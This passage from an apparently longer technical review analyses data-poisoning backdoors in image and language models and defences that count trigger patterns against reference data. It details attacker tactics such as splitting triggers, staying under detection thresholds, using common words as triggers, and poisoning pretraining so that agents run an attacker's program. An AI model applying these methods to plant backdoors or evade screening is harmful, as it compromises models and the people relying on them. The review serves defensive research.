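As the number of correctly labelled copies grows, the label z-score falls and the support gap becomes easier to detect. The attacker would need 1,350 correctly labelled copies to completely remove the trigger's association with the label, and the trigger would then appear in 3% of the training set. Using both counts therefore makes this method less attractive to an attacker, and the attack also becomes less reliable.

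The assumption that the pattern test finds every copy favours the defender. Qi and colleagues also weakened the trigger during training by dividing it into 16 pieces and putting a random half of them on each poisoned image, at lower opacity than in use. The complete trigger therefore never appears in training, but each piece appears in about half of the poisoned images. With 150 correctly labelled copies, each piece is in about 150 images, still above the 80 that the exact test needs for 100,000 patterns. The defender would have to test for single, faint pieces to find them.

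Their other attack, Adap-Patch, added one of four faint patches to each of 450 training images, then used two of the patches together at full opacity to trigger the backdoor. It succeeded 97.5% of the time, and none of the four detectors removed more than 10% of the images with the attacker's label. Each patch should be in about 112 training images, so a test that recognised the faint version could flag it, but the pair would appear only in live inputs.

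The attack works better when the trigger differs between training and use. When Qi and colleagues kept the correctly labelled copies but used the same full trigger in both, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 52.1%. They also found that their attacks became easier to detect with around 1,000 mislabelled copies, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway.

### What a fair test of the screen would include

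A test of support-rate screening should include adaptive attacks like these. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 in *SoK*. They write in the introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know how the defences work. By their own count, however, researchers considered such an attacker for about 58% of the defences, though "considered" may mean less than a thorough test.

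Other omissions were more common. Only nine of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, and most did not discuss clean models, which matches what Pichler and colleagues observed. Fewer than 5% of the defences examine only the data, before training, as a support count does, so there are few established tests to copy.

In a fair test, the defender would fix the pattern list, reference data, thresholds and tolerance before seeing the poisoned data. Otherwise the defender could add a pattern such as input length after learning that it was the trigger. The attacker would know these choices and could keep the number of poisoned examples just below a threshold, divide the poison among several patterns, or choose a pattern not on the list. The test should also include attacks that change only labels, hidden triggers, and triggers that are weaker in training than in use. If the screen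 also counts labels, the attacker should be able to add correctly labelled copies.

Defences should also be tested against simple attacks. Abad and colleagues found that an attack using an ordinary visible patch succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence, and they warn that a defence that stops a difficult attack may still fail against an easy one.

To measure false alarms, researchers would run the screen on pairs of clean datasets that differ in source and date, using the same settings as for the poisoned ones. They would then remove the flagged examples, retrain the model, and measure its accuracy on clean data and how often the attack succeeds with the trigger the attacker actually uses. For *Lilith*, that means testing the variants as well as the anchor. If the defender also plans to block live inputs that contain a flagged pattern, the researchers should report what share of triggered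 inputs this stops. The most useful single result would be the highest success rate any attack reaches after screening, at a stated false-alarm rate.

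## Language-model corpora: a few hundred poisoned documents

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, most of it from the public web. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples to make it a useful assistant. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can get text into the pretraining data without breaking into anything, but that text will be a tiny part of the whole. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text and the same percentage takes more documents.

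### The 250-document study

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

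The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

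To measure the attack's success, the researchers compared each model's output on 300 test texts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

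According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter models after 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have used only slightly too few for the larger models.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued the training of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

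Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and fine-tuning the model to answer in English almost eliminated it. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

### Fixed numbers in fine-tuning

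In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to switch to German, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas would fit as well. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

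Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with poisoned examples that contain no harmful answers. They added one word, such as "xylophone", to the end of harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the whole answer. After fine-tuning on about 50 such examples, the models almost always answered new harmful requests containing the word with "Sure". Two Llama models often then gave the harmful answer, up to about 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5 stopped after "Sure". The threshold stayed near 50 for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

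Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest of these datasets and 0.5% of the largest. If the defender compares the largest with 10,000 clean prompts, the exact test needs only 21 copies to flag a word that never occurs naturally, so it would flag "xylophone" if no clean prompt contains it. But Tan and colleagues found that the common word "make" was about as effective a trigger. If 5% of clean prompts contain "make", 50 poisoned examples give an expected z of only 1.5. A test for prompts that *end* in "make" should do much better, because few ordinary requests end that way.

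Tan and colleagues suggest looking for repeated words at the beginning or end of prompts, and for many different prompts with the same one-word answer. The second check amounts to a label-conditioned count. They tested neither check, and they note that an attacker could use several trigger words.

### When a fixed number is not enough

The number of poisoned documents needed depends on the behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) tried to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's program when the trigger appears. They poisoned only the pretraining data, 100 billion tokens of web text, and then trained the models on clean data in several stages. They counted an attack as successful if the model ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts.

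The attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 20.0% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols and 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, it succeeded on 1.4%. Each success rate comes from a single training run. The model never ran the program on the same tasks without the trigger.

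The attack worked far better with a more ordinary trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic". It succeeded on 92.7% of prompts at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and file paths the model had never seen in training worked as well as those it had. Counting exact paths could miss this trigger, but searching for any path containing the word would find every poisoned document. The poisoned documents also all contain the same web address, which a defender could count too. Hu and colleagues argue that their poison leaves little for filters to detect, but they did not test counting either pattern.

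There are other exceptions to the fixed number. In the code experiments by Wang and colleagues, 20 poisoned examples worked in a dataset of 300,000 but rarely in one of 454,451. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports the opposite effect, that adding clean fine-tuning data can make poisoned data more effective. This depends on the kind of clean data. The original clean data were number sequences, and the backdoor stopped working when the experimenters replaced all of them with general instructions.

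The share of poisoned data still affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. They used higher rates than most backdoor studies and did not measure backdoor success. Their result suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus would reduce general quality too little for ordinary tests to detect.

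### What happens to the support rate

If an attack always needs the same number of documents, the trigger's support rate approaches zero as the corpus grows. Suppose a developer trains on 100 million documents, and 250 of them contain an invented word. The support rate is 0.00025%. The developer also has 1 million trusted documents, and none of them contains the word.

If the word were equally common in both sources, the reference set should contain two or three copies. By the exact test, the probability of finding none is (100/101)^250, or about 8%. This is above the usual 5% limit, so the test does not flag the word even if it is the only pattern tested.

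The table shows the same calculation for other corpus sizes. The last column gives the number of reference documents the developer needs to flag the 250 copies when testing 100,000 patterns.

| Training documents | Support rate of 250 copies | Probability of no copies in 1 million reference documents | Reference documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | practically zero | 60,000 |
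| 10 million | 0.0025% | less than 1 in a billion | 600,000 |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | 8% | 6 million |
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 78% | 60 million |

If the reference set is always 6% as large as the training set, 250 copies are as easy to find among a billion documents as among a million, even though their support rate is lower. The difficulty is building a large enough reference set, because a developer who can collect a billion web pages cannot easily find 60 million that an attacker could not have touched.

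Testing a billion phrases instead of 100,000 raises the requirement for the 100-million-document corpus only from 6 million to 10 million reference documents.

Natural occurrences of the trigger are harder to overcome. If the trigger already appears in 10,000 of the 100 million documents, 250 extra copies would not stand out among 100,000 patterns, however much reference data is available. Ignoring capitals and punctuation can create this problem unnecessarily, because a program that does so would confuse the trigger in the 250-document study with "sudo", a common command in instructions for Linux computers.

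### Using a count instead of a rate

A shift tolerance set as a fixed rate allows more poisoned documents as the corpus grows. Even a tolerance of 0.001 percentage points, 1/500 of the one in the review example, allows 1,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 million.

The developer could instead set a threshold on the count, for example by examining every pattern that occurs in at least 100 training documents and nowhere in the reference data. This threshold stays the same as the corpus grows. It would catch the successful attacks in the 250-document study if the reference data did not contain the trigger, but it would miss the 50 examples that were enough for an attack during fine-tuning.

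The drawback is that many harmless patterns also qualify. Suppose a million harmless phrases each occur in 250 of the 100 million training documents. About 80,000 of them would be missing from a reference set of 1 million documents by chance. With 10 million reference documents, almost none would be missing by chance. Those still missing would mostly be phrases concentrated on a few websites, such as the name of a local business.

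Another difficulty is that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data could make the page longer without raising the support count, as Anthropic notes. Developers usually cut long documents into pieces before training, so they could count the pieces instead.

### Counting by source and by time

A web corpus has no natural test split, and a random split would contain the same poison. But the developer can divide the corpus by website, contributor or date and compare each part with the rest. This needs no separate trusted set, and the trigger may be much more common in one part than in the whole corpus.

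If all 250 poisoned documents are on one website with 10,000 pages, the trigger appears on 2.5% of its pages. When the site is compared with the rest of the 100-million-document corpus, the exact test needs only two poisoned pages to flag the trigger among 100,000 patterns. But it would also flag the site's name, its authors' names and its footer text. Comparing the site with its own earlier pages avoids most of these false alarms. If there are 10,000 earlier pages and none contains the trigger, 21 poisoned pages are enough to flag it.

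Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so a developer could compare each article with a version from before the attack.

Dividing the corpus by date works similarly. Suppose it consists of 100 monthly collections of a million documents each. If all the poison is in one month, it makes up 0.025% of that month's documents. Five copies are enough to flag it against the other 99 months, even after correcting for testing 100,000 patterns in every month. But new products, events and people would produce the same sudden rise.

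An attacker can evade these comparisons by spreading the documents over many websites and months. The developer could then count websites instead of documents, which would rule out a business name that appears 250 times on its own site. But the developer would again need enough reference data to detect the excess, because no single part of the corpus would contain many copies of the trigger.

These figures are calculations, and none of the poisoning studies above tested such counts. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they did not test that either. They consider it more practical to check a model's actions before it takes them, for example by asking a person to approve risky commands.

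### Filtering by gradients

GradSentry, the filter by Zhao and colleagues, scores training examples by their effect on a model's weights, so the defender needs both the data and a model. It flagged every poisoned example in the main tests, even when the trigger was a biblical writing style that a search for specific words might miss.

It also discarded some data when there was no poison. It kept an average of 97.2% of the examples in four clean datasets, with a range of 89.4% to 99.9%. Two older filters, which look for clusters of similar examples, kept 79.4% and 73.4%.

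Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and tried to make the poisoned examples look more normal to it. The filter still caught all of them. However, all the attacks in the study added the same web link to the model's answers, so the results do not show whether the filter would catch a harmless-looking answer such as "Sure".

The lowest poisoning rate tested, 1%, is 4,000 times the rate in the 100-million-document example. Zhao and colleagues say using the filter in pretraining needs further investigation. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, filtering 100 million examples would take 23 to 58 days on one processor. Web documents are often longer than the questions in their tests, so it would probably take longer. If the filter wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean documents, a developer would also have to find 250 poisoned documents among 2.8 million harmless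 ones.

To help with this, the developer could compare how often patterns occur in the flagged documents, as the suspect data, and in the other 97 million, as the reference. If the filter had caught all the poison, five copies of an invented word would be enough for the exact test to flag it among 100,000 patterns. Harmless phrases typical of unusual documents would also be more common in the flagged documents, so the developer would still need to read some examples.

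### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for defenders who have a fine-tuned model but not its training data. The method needs the weights of the suspect model and of the model it was fine-tuned from, along with about five clean models fine-tuned from that same original model. The defender never has to run the suspect model.

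The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect model's weights and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token. These raw scores are not very useful, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual range in the clean models and reports the token that stands out most.

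In tests on 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model, the token the method reported was always part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. Khilar also used the highest score to decide whether a model had a backdoor. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models. A version that adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even with a true rate of 39% there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms.

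For comparison, Khilar cites an earlier method that runs the suspect model and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without any false alarms.

Attackers who knew how the weight-based method worked could hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor or making the model less accurate. Khilar tested only models with up to half a billion parameters, on one artificial task with 12.5% of the training data poisoned. The method would also be of little use against the 250-document attack, because a backdoor planted in pretraining is already in the original model, and subtracting that model's weights largely removes it.

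If the training data are available, the defender can look up the examples that contain "ledger" and count the phrases around it to help turn the reported token into a full trigger. Frequency alone would not identify the trigger in Khilar's experiments, because harmless decoys such as "Safety ledger:" were just as common. A label-conditioned count should separate them, because only the trigger appeared with answers that repeated the user's mistakes.

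Testing a single suspected pattern also takes less reference data. In the 100-million-document example, a defender who already suspected the invented word would need about 1.2 million clean reference documents to confirm the excess, instead of the 6 million needed to find it among 100,000 patterns.
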